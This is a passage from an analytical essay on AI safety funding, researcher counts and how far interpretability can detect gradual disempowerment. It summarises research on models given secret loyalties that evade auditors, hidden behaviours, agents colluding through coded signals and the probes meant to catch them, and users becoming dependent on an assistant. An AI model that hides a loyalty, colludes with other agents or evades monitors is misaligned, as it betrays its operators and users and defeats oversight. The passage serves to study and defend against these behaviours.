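One reader of the forum post didn't see how the proposal addressed gradual disempowerment, because the problem was incentives rather than understanding. The reader argued that Kulveit and colleagues had described the danger before it happened, so people could lose control while knowing exactly what was going on, and an AI that explained the process to them wouldn't stop it.

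This partly misses the point of the proposal, which is for a model to teach people how it works, not how a civilisation declines. But the objection also applies to the official, who may know exactly why the system treats evicted families badly and still approve its decisions because her manager counts the cases she closes. The office also controls the model that teaches her, and could tell it to explain individual decisions but not the targets behind them. In another forum discussion, a commenter imagined asking a wise and well-behaved AI about gradual disempowerment. The AI agreed that the government needed massive reform, said its overseers wouldn't let it advise on anything that might destabilise the state, and offered mental health tips instead.

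The reply to the objection was only that agentic interpretability would help with gradual disempowerment by narrowing the gap between the work that AI agents do and the work that a person understands or takes part in.

Cost explains part of that gap, so the reply is also about incentives. Suppose an AI decides a case for £1, and an official who costs £30 an hour needs 20 minutes to understand and check the decision. Her check adds £10 to each case. If the AI's explanations are good enough to cut her time to 5 minutes, her check adds only £2.50. A ministry willing to pay £3 a case to avoid wrongful refusals would then keep her, though it wouldn't have at £10. But a ministry that cares only about cost would still replace her, because a case costs £1 without her and £3.50 with her.

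Cheaper AI could also undo the gain. If the office used to review each claim once a year and now has the AI do it every week, spending 5 minutes checking each decision would take 260 minutes a year per claimant, compared with 20 under the old system. The official would fall behind even if the AI were an excellent teacher. Agentic interpretability would probably help most where a law already requires a person to approve every refusal, because she could then evaluate each refusal rather than just sign it.

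## Where the money and the researchers go

Funders' announcements since 2025 make it possible to check some of the critics' claims. The largest grants do favour research on individual models over research on slow risks, but most of the money for model research goes to work other than interpretability. Companies and universities seem to pay for much of interpretability research themselves.

### What funders pay for

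Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is among the largest philanthropic funders of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (such as training new researchers) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

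The announcement doesn't break these totals down by research area, and the totals seem to leave out much of the funder's policy work, where many projects on slow risks would belong. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance was a separate call with a January 2026 deadline.

Coefficient Giving's biggest grants give a better idea of its priorities. Its largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts the sum at $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that a model which behaves well in training will also behave well on long real-world tasks, where conditions are hard to control. This research is on models but relies mainly on theory.

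Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years. It is best known for AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely out of models that may be trying to escape their developers' control. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three years and is adding work on the economics of AI. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received an initial $10 million for an institute meant to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety.

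In 2025 the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, also invited proposals for technical safety research. It listed 21 research areas and starred its favourites, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards (Open Philanthropy, 2025). It planned to spend $40 million, according to O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues' *Expert Survey* (2025).

Governments and companies also fund alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund that received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and made its first 60 awards in February 2026. OpenAI, which calls the fund one of the largest for independent alignment research, contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million in its own announcement). At that exchange rate, the whole fund is worth about $36 million, a third of Resolution's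 guaranteed funding.

One Alignment Project grant went to a team that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT. The team will use the theory of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems and how to design the institutions and rules around systems in use. This work is closer to Critch's concerns than to building probes, although it is funded from an alignment budget.

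The table classifies these sums by the main purpose of the work.

| Funder or programme | Date | Sum | Purpose | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety call | 2025 | $40m planned | 21 areas of technical research | Models, various methods |
| Coefficient Giving, grant to Resolution | 2026 | $108m, plus up to $52m | Theory and experiments on alignment | Models, mainly not interpretability |
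| Coefficient Giving, grant to Redwood Research | 2026 | Over $70m for two years | AI control and related research | Models, mainly not interpretability |
| Coefficient Giving, grant to Epoch AI | 2026 | $68m for three years | Data on AI progress, economics of AI | Partly systemic |
| Coefficient Giving, grant to Tsimerman's institute | 2026 | $10m at first | Interesting mathematicians in AI safety | Not yet clear |
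| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | February 2026 | £27m | First 60 projects and later rounds | Mostly models, some on institutions |

If Resolution gets its full grant, the four Coefficient Giving grants from 2026 come to about $308 million, three quarters of it for Resolution and Redwood. None of the four is mainly for interpretability. But Coefficient Giving chose these examples to show how quickly it was growing, and the other $700 million or so could include many interpretability grants. Still, the examples make it harder to argue that philanthropists have put everything into interpretability.

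A smaller call focuses more directly on AI's effects on society. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a Coefficient Giving programme of $10 million to $30 million on human health and wellbeing as AI advances, especially in low- and middle-income countries. The programme funds research, policy and putting policies into practice, and is explicitly not a call for new AI tools. A study of who loses work at a hospital that adopts AI might qualify, but a study of how governments behave once they no longer need their citizens is less clearly eligible.

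Other funders support work on systems with many participants. The Cooperative AI Foundation helps fund tools for testing how several AIs behave together, and the UK has a separate scheme called Systemic AI Safety Grants. Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024, contributes to the Alignment Project and had four relevant funding calls open in March 2026, according to *Event Recap* (2026) from TDAI, a research institute at Ohio State University.

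Anyone who adds up such announcements is likely to count some money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments that FAR.AI, a research group, received in 2025. Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences were among the main donors, so part of that $30 million is probably already included in Coefficient Giving's $351 million. Several grants also cover two or three years, so one year's commitments can far exceed what researchers spend that year.

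### How many people do the work

Interpretability's share of the field is much larger when measured by number of researchers. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the field into research agendas and estimates how many full-time researchers each has. It estimates 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. Its estimates for all 14 agendas that it groups as looking inside models add up to between 384 and 934, compared with between 40 and 65 for the six agendas on groups of AIs and on the values and institutions around them.

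On these figures, research on model internals has between 6 and 23 times as many people. The gap in publications is smaller, with 202 listed papers and posts compared with 62. The agenda closest to gradual disempowerment, which tries to align institutions, economies and cultures as well as individual AIs, has 5 to 10 researchers and 13 listed publications.

These estimates are rough. Arb Research, which produced the review with money from Coefficient Giving, says its staff aren't specialists in most of the subjects and spent about two hours on each entry. Some researchers work on several agendas, so the totals probably include them more than once. The 14 agendas also include a little work that isn't interpretability, such as comparisons between AI systems and human brains.

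The review's scope matters more than these errors. Arb Research left out policy, strategy and what it calls indirect risk, so it did not count political scientists who study how ministries hand decisions to AI, for example. The ratio compares two kinds of technical research, so critics can't use it to show how many people study slow risks.

The review's categories can obscure work on slow risks. Kim and colleagues offered agentic interpretability as a strategy against gradual disempowerment, but the review lists their proposal under pragmatic interpretability. Measuring how much work addresses slow risks would require sorting the papers by purpose. By that standard, the work of the economists in the Alignment Project would also count.

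Interpretability doesn't have the most researchers in technical safety either. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on adjusting models' outputs after their main training, mostly at AI companies. The criticism that safety research concentrates too much on individual models would apply more strongly to this work than to interpretability, though companies would do most of it anyway to make their products usable.

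Most of the largest grants go to other areas, yet hundreds of people work on interpretability. The most likely explanation is that AI companies and universities employ many of them. The review lists researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI under several interpretability agendas, and Critch predicted in 2020 that companies would increasingly pay for this work.

### What specialists would fund

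O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to judge 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. For each area they knew, respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed with two statements.

O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 research areas that had enough ratings on two claims. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress. Each area's score was the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25.

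| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 8 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 |
| Network effects and destabilising dynamics among agents | 4.33 | 3.83 | 16.61 | 18 |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 | 3.43 | 11.57 | 55 |
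| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 |

Multi-agent security scored 0.8 points better than applied interpretability, but with six to eight people rating each area, the difference means very little. The variances that O'Brien and colleagues published imply a standard error of about 1.4 points for each score.

The 6.6-point gap between applied interpretability and circuit analysis is harder to dismiss. It is about twice its standard error, even though the raters disagreed more about circuits than about almost anything else. Raters mostly judged fields they knew well, which makes the low average more striking. However, all three people who rated the importance of a mechanistic understanding of how language models reason gave it the top score. O'Brien and colleagues list that subject among those that probably need more than two years and $10 million.

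These specialists favoured applied interpretability and were divided over the ambitious kind, but they did not think the field as a whole deserved less money. They gave these views months before Google DeepMind's team announced its own change of direction. Cammarata's work on neurons came after that announcement and might have raised the scores for circuits had it appeared earlier.

The survey provides much weaker evidence about slow risks. O'Brien and colleagues excluded governance and research on how AI and society affect each other. One of their 105 areas was methods for reducing the concentration of power, but they dropped it because no more than two people rated either its importance or its tractability. Of the 43 people who described their background, 84 per cent worked in machine learning or computer science and 7 per cent, or about three people, worked in public policy.

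The high ratings for multi-agent research don't fill this gap, because much of that research concerns agents that attack or collude with one another, which could do great damage within hours. The research area on network effects is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, but people could lose influence even if every agent in the network behaved predictably. The survey's definition of harm may also miss gradual disempowerment, which might begin in a booming economy, with few deaths and no measurable loss of output.

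O'Brien and colleagues recommend that funders with less than $10 million pay for oversight tools, places to test groups of agents, and independent tests of dangerous capabilities. Their recommendations are sensible for the questions they asked. A funder choosing between interpretability and research on welfare states would need to ask a group with more economists and political scientists.

### What belongs in the total

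Philanthropic grants provide hundreds of millions of dollars for research on models and much less for work on AI's effects on society, but interpretability is not a particular focus of the largest grants. Interpretability looks much bigger if company staff are included, though the economists at some AI companies would then count toward work on societal effects.

Venture capital widens the imbalance further. The interpretability startup Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to an announcement on PR Newswire. The $150 million equals 43 per cent of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. But investors expect Goodfire to sell something, and they would count a tool that helps a customer build a cheaper model as a success whether or not it made anyone safer.

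Including researchers in economics and political science may reverse the result. On Arb Research's figures, another 319 to 894 people would have to work on slow risks to match the number working on model internals. That is the staff of 6 to 18 large economics departments, assuming 50 professors in each. The world has far more economists than that, but most of them study other topics, such as exchange rates or school choice.

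Some work by economists and political scientists bears directly on the argument about gradual disempowerment. A labour economist who measures whether wages fall when firms adopt AI is testing the argument's first step, and a political scientist who studies why Norway stayed a democracy after finding oil is testing another. Neither has to mention AI safety, and a count based on AI safety organisations would miss both.

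Still, not every study of wages or oil should count as work on slow risks. The distinctive claim is that losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another, and a researcher can spend a career on one of these without asking about the other two. A fair total would include the labour economist's measurements as evidence without assuming that anyone was studying how the three interact. The review counts only 5 to 10 people working on aligning institutions and economies, who are probably closer to doing that.

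The right total also depends on the decision it is meant to inform. A government that wants to know whether it understands the danger should count everyone who produces relevant evidence, including economists who have never heard of gradual disempowerment. A donor should care more about who would go unfunded without her. If a thousand labour economists already have secure jobs, she may decide to spend on something else, or to pay a few of them to study AI.

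### Which money could move

Much of the money in these totals can't move to slow risks. Goodfire's investors hold shares in the company and won't give them up to fund research on parliaments. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service, which can't pay for a sociologist's interviews. The backers of the Alignment Project gave their money for alignment, though the grant to Bergemann and Morris shows that its managers can interpret the term broadly.

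The reasons donors give can also tie money to a purpose. When the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced the new donors in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research tackled it. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment might want slower adoption in some offices. A minister who funds alignment research partly to speed up adoption is unlikely to also fund efforts to slow it there.

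Philanthropic money is easier to redirect. Coefficient Giving says that it wants to keep growing as long as it finds projects worth supporting, and that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution's process took six weeks. If someone brought it a convincing plan for studying slow risks, a handful of people could approve funding within weeks.

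Funding for work on slow risks might not have to come from interpretability. Coefficient Giving says that its work is limited mainly by staff time and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, a good proposal on slow risks would compete more for grantmakers' attention and able researchers than for money.

Limited staff time can still put research on slow risks at a disadvantage. Suppose every grant takes one person two weeks to investigate, whatever its size. She could approve $70 million for Redwood in two weeks, but giving out the same amount in grants of $200,000 would mean investigating 350 proposals, which would take her more than 13 years. The real difference is smaller because large grants usually need more scrutiny, but a funder in a hurry still has good reason to prefer established organisations. Most of the projects available to fund in research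 on gradual disempowerment are small, such as those on Douglas's list.

One solution is to give a lump sum to an organisation that hands it out in small amounts. Resolution's grant already includes a small budget of this kind, for other people's alignment research and for shared services. Coefficient Giving could do the same for slow risks if it found an organisation it trusted. It also has a programme, Project Tailwind, for people who want to start ambitious AI safety organisations, and says part of its job is to help create ones that ought to exist.

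Researchers are harder to redirect than money, because someone who has spent five years studying neural networks may be no better at studying a welfare ministry than any other clever graduate. Resolution says that it pays well above nonprofit and academic norms, so an economist who could work on either alignment or slow risks might choose alignment for the pay. An organisation that studied slow risks would probably need to offer similar salaries, which would use up its grants faster.

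Some of the $160 million may become available. If Resolution can't hire enough people or doesn't need the extra computing, Coefficient Giving won't have to pay all of the conditional $52 million. Even a tenth of that would be $5.2 million, enough to pay 26 researchers for a year if each cost $200,000. The money would come from theoretical alignment research, so it wouldn't reduce interpretability funding.

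New donors may matter more than any transfer between existing budgets. Resolution expects that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's planned IPO could bring an enormous amount of philanthropic money into AI safety. Most of that money is not yet committed to any field, and critics would probably find it easier to influence where it first goes than to persuade a foundation to close a programme it already likes.

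O'Brien and colleagues point out that companies might invest too little in methods for finding dangerous abilities, because a developer may want to understate such abilities to satisfy regulators. If charities left all interpretability research to companies because companies were already paying for it, the tools that continued to be developed might be the ones companies wanted. A charity could instead pay for independent audits and leave general research on model internals to companies.

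### How much better would work on slow risks have to be?

Suppose a donor must spend her next pound on either interpretability or slow risks. The figures here are invented. She thinks 60 per cent of the total risk comes from an abrupt takeover and 40 per cent from gradual disempowerment. A pound spent on interpretability removes a tiny fraction of the abrupt risk, and she calls that fraction 1. On the same scale, it removes 0.25 from the gradual risk. A pound spent on slow risks removes 0.1 from the abrupt risk and an unknown amount, s, from the gradual risk.

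The value of each pound is then

interpretability: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70

slow risks: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × s = 0.06 + 0.4s

The two are equal when s is 1.6, so moving the pound is justified only if work on slow risks is more than 1.6 times as effective against gradual disempowerment as interpretability is against a takeover. The threshold is this far above 1 because the donor thinks a takeover is the larger risk and expects interpretability to help a little with both.

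These values are for the next pound, and they would change as she moved more money. If the best projects on slow risks were worth 2.4 and each million pounds spent lowered that by 0.1, she should move about £8 million, assuming interpretability didn't become more valuable as its funding shrank. She can't work out s from O'Brien and colleagues' scores, because a researcher who gives one area a 4 and another a 2 agrees more strongly with a statement about the first, but may not think work on it would do twice as much good.

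The result is very sensitive to how she divides the risk. If g is the share that comes from gradual disempowerment and the other figures stay the same, the threshold is

s = 0.9 × (1 − g) / g + 0.25

If g is 20 per cent, work on slow risks would need to score 3.85. If g is 60 per cent, it would need to score only 0.85, so a pound spent on slow risks could be less effective against its target than a pound spent on interpretability is against its own, and still do more good.

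Suppose the donor considers only catastrophe despite aligned AI, which she treats as gradual, and catastrophe from misaligned AI, which she treats as abrupt. Davidson puts the odds of the first against the second at one to ten, which makes g 1/11 and the threshold 9.25. Few funders would expect any project on slow risks to reach that threshold.

But Davidson thinks that extreme concentration of power is as likely as a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If the donor counts it among the slow risks, g rises to 11/21 and the threshold falls to about 1.07. Some of that risk belongs with the sudden risks, because a small group could seize power in a coup. She has to decide how much of it she expects to happen slowly before she compares budgets.

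## What reading single models can show about institutions

The donor in that example assumed that the percentage reduction in risk from each pound spent on interpretability would be a quarter as large for the gradual risk as for the abrupt one. Whether a quarter is generous depends on how much anyone can learn about an institution by reading the models inside it. One way to find the limit is to imagine an inspector who can read every model perfectly, and ask which changes she would still miss.

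### Two firms

Suppose, with invented figures, that two firms of equal size sell the same product and use the same AI model. The cautious firm leaves 20 per cent of its decisions to the model and grows by 2 per cent a year. The automated firm leaves 80 per cent to the model, which makes the firm quicker and cheaper, so it grows by 6 per cent a year. At the start, AI makes 50 per cent of the decisions in this market.

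After 20 years the cautious firm is 1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49 times its original size, and the automated firm is 1.06²⁰ ≈ 3.21 times its own. The automated firm now has about 68 per cent of the market. Weighting each firm's policy by its size gives

0.32 × 20 + 0.68 × 80 ≈ 61 per cent

so people have gone from making half the decisions to making 39 per cent of them. Neither firm changed its policy, and the model is the same one they started with. The inspector could compare its internals in the first year and the last and find no difference.

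She would have trouble even if she could watch every copy of the model at work. If each firm made a million decisions a year at the start, she would see the number of AI decisions rise from 1 million to about 2.9 million. But she would see the same rise if the market had nearly tripled and people still made half the decisions. To tell these two cases apart, she would need to know how many decisions people made, and those decisions never pass through a model. The firms' records or a survey of their staff might show that number.

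She would also need to know what the decisions were about. Handing over the choice of delivery routes may not take meaningful influence away from anyone, but handing over hiring might.

### The general rule

Biologists have a formula for this kind of change, because natural selection can alter a population in which no individual changes. It is called the Price equation, after George Price, who derived it while working on the evolution of altruism. In its simple form,

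Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is a firm's level of delegation, w is the factor by which the firm grew over the period, and a bar marks an average across firms. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if firms that delegate more also tend to grow more. In the example, the firms' delegation levels are 0.3 above and below their average, and their growth factors are 0.86 above and below their average of 2.35. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.86 ≈ 0.26. Dividing by 2.35 gives 0.11, which is the rise from 50 to 61 per cent.

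The same arithmetic would apply to ministries competing for budgets or websites competing for readers. If organizations that delegate more also grow faster, average delegation rises without anyone choosing it. If delegation and growth are unrelated, the average stays the same, and if customers prefer dealing with people, it may fall.

This simple form assumes that no firm changes its policy, that no new firms enter, and (for the interpretation given here) that the number of decisions a firm makes grows in proportion to its size. If the firms start at different sizes, the averages and the covariance must give more weight to the larger ones. The equation also doesn't explain why the automated firm grew faster, and it can't predict the next 20 years without growth rates for that period. If the firm had grown because of a better product, average delegation would have risen by the same 11 points,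 but a law limiting delegation would not have slowed the firm's growth.

The full equation adds a term for changes inside firms:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

where Δz is the change in a firm's own policy and E is an average across firms. Jedlička's objection that people would resist belongs in this term. Suppose strikes and complaints make the automated firm cut its delegation from 80 to 64 per cent over the 20 years. The average then ends at about 50 per cent, where it started. So resistance can cancel the effect of selection, though in this case it takes a cut of 16 points at the firm that is winning. Competition might instead lead the cautious firm to copy its rival, and then the average would reach 80.

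Unless a firm adopts a new policy, selection also can't raise the average above 80 per cent, and the rise slows as the average nears that limit, to about 8 points in the second 20 years. For people to end up deciding nothing, some firm would have to choose to delegate more than any firm does now. That choice would leave traces in contracts and budgets, which somebody could look for. The example therefore supports the claim by Kulveit and colleagues that people can lose influence while every model works as intended, but it gives no reason to think they would lose all of it.

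*Interpreting Agentic Systems* argues that the behaviour of a system built from many AI components can't be reduced to the sum of explanations of its parts. In the two-firm market, though, the average follows exactly from the firms' sizes, growth and policies. The inspector lacks these facts because they aren't in the model, and better interpretability can't put them there.

### A model with a hidden loyalty

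Defenders of interpretability have a stronger argument when a whole society uses the same model, because a fact about the model can then be a fact about the society. For example, one flaw can make hundreds of services fail together. Their strongest example is a model that secretly works for someone. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one intentionally given to a model so that it advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users being told. The actor could be a government, a company or an executive at the firm that built the model.

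Suppose 300 councils use the same model to score bids for contracts, and someone has made it slightly favour one supplier. If this preference decides 900 contracts a year, each council sees about three surprising results, too few to arouse suspicion. A national register of contracts might show that the supplier wins unusually often, but not whether it wins because its bids are better. Finding the preference inside the model would explain all 900 cases at once.

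No one has publicly documented a case quite like this. The nearest example in a widely used model is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, people discovered that it was consulting Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it doesn't meet the agenda's definition, which requires intent. The discovery also didn't require interpretability, because users could see the model searching for Musk's posts.

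A deliberate loyalty could be much harder to find. The agenda describes an experiment by Lamerton and Roger, who trained small Qwen models to favour someone under narrow conditions. With a realistic amount of access, auditors who could only question the models failed to distinguish them from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind of loyalty to look for. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the position paper that the agenda summarises, treats such results as evidence that the danger is already practical.

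An interpretability researcher would look for signs that the model gives one person or organisation a special role in deciding what to do. She would compare the supplier with similar suppliers, since a model has some internal representation of every company it knows about. According to the agenda, loyalty may be hard to separate from ordinary knowledge, and a loyalty with a narrow trigger may leave little trace. A loyalty that affects everything the model does should leave more, but researchers don't yet know whether they can build a model with such a loyalty to practise on.

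It is also unclear whether looking inside a model is the best way to find hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (2026) describes 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it won't admit to, including secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. An AI investigator tried to uncover them with different sets of tools. Internal tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only questioned the model, especially those that used other models to generate varied prompts. Some tools that worked well on their own were of little use once the investigator had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results. These findings don't contradict Lamerton and Roger's experiment, because varied prompts are likely to miss a loyalty with a narrow trigger.

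Hidden loyalties matter more as institutions delegate more to AI, because whoever controls the loyalty then controls more decisions, so gradual disempowerment makes interpretability more valuable. But a secretly loyal model leaves some human in charge, and the worst outcome may be sudden. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is mainly about a small group using such models to concentrate power and, at the extreme, to stage a coup. For the councils, a hidden loyalty is also a fault in the model, and finding every one would leave the two-firm market unchanged.

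### A political slant

If a model that millions of people consult consistently describes one government more kindly than another, it might shift public opinion, even if the slant is not secret and serves nobody in particular. No single conversation would reveal the size of that shift.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a way to search for such slants without knowing in advance what they are. A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns one dictionary of features for two models at once. This version reserves a small part of the dictionary for features that only one model has. Comparing Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, with Meta's Llama 3 8B, the researchers found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Adjusting the Qwen feature changed how far the model censored its answers and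 followed the party's account of events. Strengthening the Llama feature affected how far the model promoted American exceptionalism, but suppressing it had no interpretable effect.

The method is promising because it found Chinese censorship without anyone having to think of testing for it. But it only finds differences between models, so it would miss a slant that both models shared. If every leading model favoured, say, letting AI make more decisions, comparing them in pairs might not reveal it. A researcher would have to look through the features the models share or compare their answers with what people think.

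Even if researchers understand a model's slant well, they cannot tell how it affects a society without knowing how many people read the model's answers and whether those people change their minds. A mild bias in a trusted model could have more influence than an extreme bias in one that everybody distrusts, and could even decide an election. Surveys and experiments with readers could measure that influence.

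### A week of conversations

A single model that encouraged people to depend on it would also affect a whole society. The largest study of this, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their co-authors were Douglas and Duvenaud.

To protect users' privacy, AI models did most of the reading. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that users would come away with false beliefs, leave moral judgements to the AI, or let it make personal decisions that ought to reflect their own values. For example, some users asked for the exact wording of every message to a romantic partner, sent it, and came back for the next one. The researchers mostly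 measured potential for harm, because transcripts rarely show what users truly value or what they did afterwards.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The rate for handing over personal decisions was about 1 in 6,000, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. Users showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and of having acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three dangers, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use.

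Even these low rates would affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would carry a severe potential for false beliefs. But a rate this low is sensitive to small errors in grading. If the grader wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent. More than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose test on a scale with only four levels. The first filter also discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the figures as precise.

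The researchers also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least moderate potential for harm rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward more personal conversations doesn't fully explain the increase. They couldn't identify the cause. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and the kind of person who does so may have changed during the year.

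Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, except when they had already acted on the AI's advice or moral judgement and appeared to regret it. A company that trained its models to win approval could therefore unintentionally reward dependence. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, which scores possible answers during training in place of a human judge. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the AI to take over, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and picked the answers that the preference model scored highest. Picking them this way made little difference to how often the AI took over, so training on these scores would probably neither create the problem nor remove it.

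That last result is a good example for defenders, because a fact about one scoring model could affect everyone who uses the assistants trained with it. But the researchers found it by examining outputs and didn't need activations. Interpretability might add something if a model represented that a user was becoming dependent and flattered her anyway.

The study measures something different from gradual disempowerment. A woman could leave every conversation with a model well informed and true to her values and still lose her job to it. Sharma and colleagues also don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless people need it to understand their situation or act on their values. Their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That makes sense for one person, but losing a skill can matter more for an office. If the caseworkers at the benefits office forgot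 how to assess a claim, the office couldn't go back to making the decisions itself, even if each caseworker's conversations with the AI were healthy.

Sharma and colleagues do suggest how the two might be connected. Before people have to compete with AI working alone, they will compete with teams of people and AI. If the teams that defer most to their AI also get the most done, they will grow at the expense of the others, and the values behind the work will change. This is the two-firm example with deference in place of delegation. Testing it would require matching how teams talk to their AI with how fast they grow, which can't be done with a week of anonymous conversations.

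### Groups of agents

Some researchers have begun to look inside several models at once. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tried to detect AI agents that secretly work together against the wishes of the people who deployed them. They put a probe on each agent and combined the scores to judge whether the group was colluding.

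Combining them is difficult because nobody knows in advance which agents are colluding. Among n agents there are

2ⁿ − n − 1

possible groups of two or more, which is 26 for five agents and 1,013 for ten. A detector can average the evidence over all these groups or go by the most suspicious one. Which is better depends on how many agents collude and how strong a signal each of them produces, and no known method is best in every case.

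The researchers trained their probes on simulated committee meetings, then tested them on blackjack games in which some players passed information about the cards through coded public signals. For each of four models, the best method had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random colluding group as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. Claude Sonnet, which read the transcripts after seeing a few examples from the committee meetings, caught 11 of 20 colluding groups. The probes did worse in settings where agents had started colluding without instructions. In one of those settings, the arrangement was mentioned in the transcripts of only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so a reliable internal monitor would have been especially useful there.

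Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found that a probe could score well in the earlier tests by detecting the instruction to collude, because every colluding agent had received one and no honest agent had. When they added agents that received the same instruction and refused, a probe trained in the published way scored 0.46. Their reconstruction of another detector flagged 85 per cent of the refusers, almost the same share as the 88 per cent of colluders it flagged.

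The researchers' best new probe seemed to separate the two perfectly, but its score fell from 1.00 to 0.61 once they removed the instruction from what the agents could see. They did find some sign of the decision itself. When agents with identical instructions could choose for themselves, a probe trained on those choices scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. Set to raise a false alarm in only 1 per cent of honest episodes, it caught 45 per cent of attempts to collude. Reading the public discussion caught about 5 per cent, because in more than half of the attempts no colluder argued for the plan in public before the vote.

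So internal evidence about a group can reveal something that its conversation doesn't. But it is still evidence of misbehaviour, and the two firms had no secret arrangement. Pricing is closer to the slow risks. Rose and colleagues cite experiments in which AI pricing agents settled on higher prices than competition would normally allow, although nobody had told them to collude. A competition authority could discover this from prices and costs without examining any model's internals. It might then want to examine them to find out whether the agents had coordinated or had each responded separately to the same market, because the law may treat those cases differently.

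### Whole systems

A hospital or bank is likely to use AI in a system where one component plans, another looks up records, and a third writes the recommendation. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues argued in *Accountable Deployment of Agentic AI Demands Layered, System-Level Interpretability* (2026) that explaining one model's output misses failures that build up over many steps in such a system. They proposed constant, lightweight monitoring, with deeper investigation when something looked wrong.

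Their scheme has five layers, applied in order: the system's visible behavior, the internals of its models, the connection between those internals and the system's reasoning, the coordination among its agents, and its safety limits. In their example, a system's referrals for palliative care begin to drift from what they should be. Monitoring detects the change, and investigators trace it to how the system weights its stored memories and passes work between components. A clinician then takes over. Someone who examined only the final recommendation might find it sensible given the information the last component had received.

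The proposal offers only an illustrative case, so it doesn't show that the method would work in a real hospital. It also covers only the hospital's software. The records it calls for could show that a clinician approved 400 referrals in an afternoon, but not that the hospital had stopped training clinicians to make those decisions themselves.

*Conversable Complexity* (2026) proposes using what groups of agents leave behind where they work, such as shared files, as a cheaper source of evidence about them. The term for this is stigmergic interpretability, from "stigmergy", the biologists' word for how ants coordinate through the trails they leave. An office could do something similar by keeping every draft and recording whether a person or an AI had changed it. Over several years, the drafts would show whether people were still making corrections.

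### Matching questions to evidence

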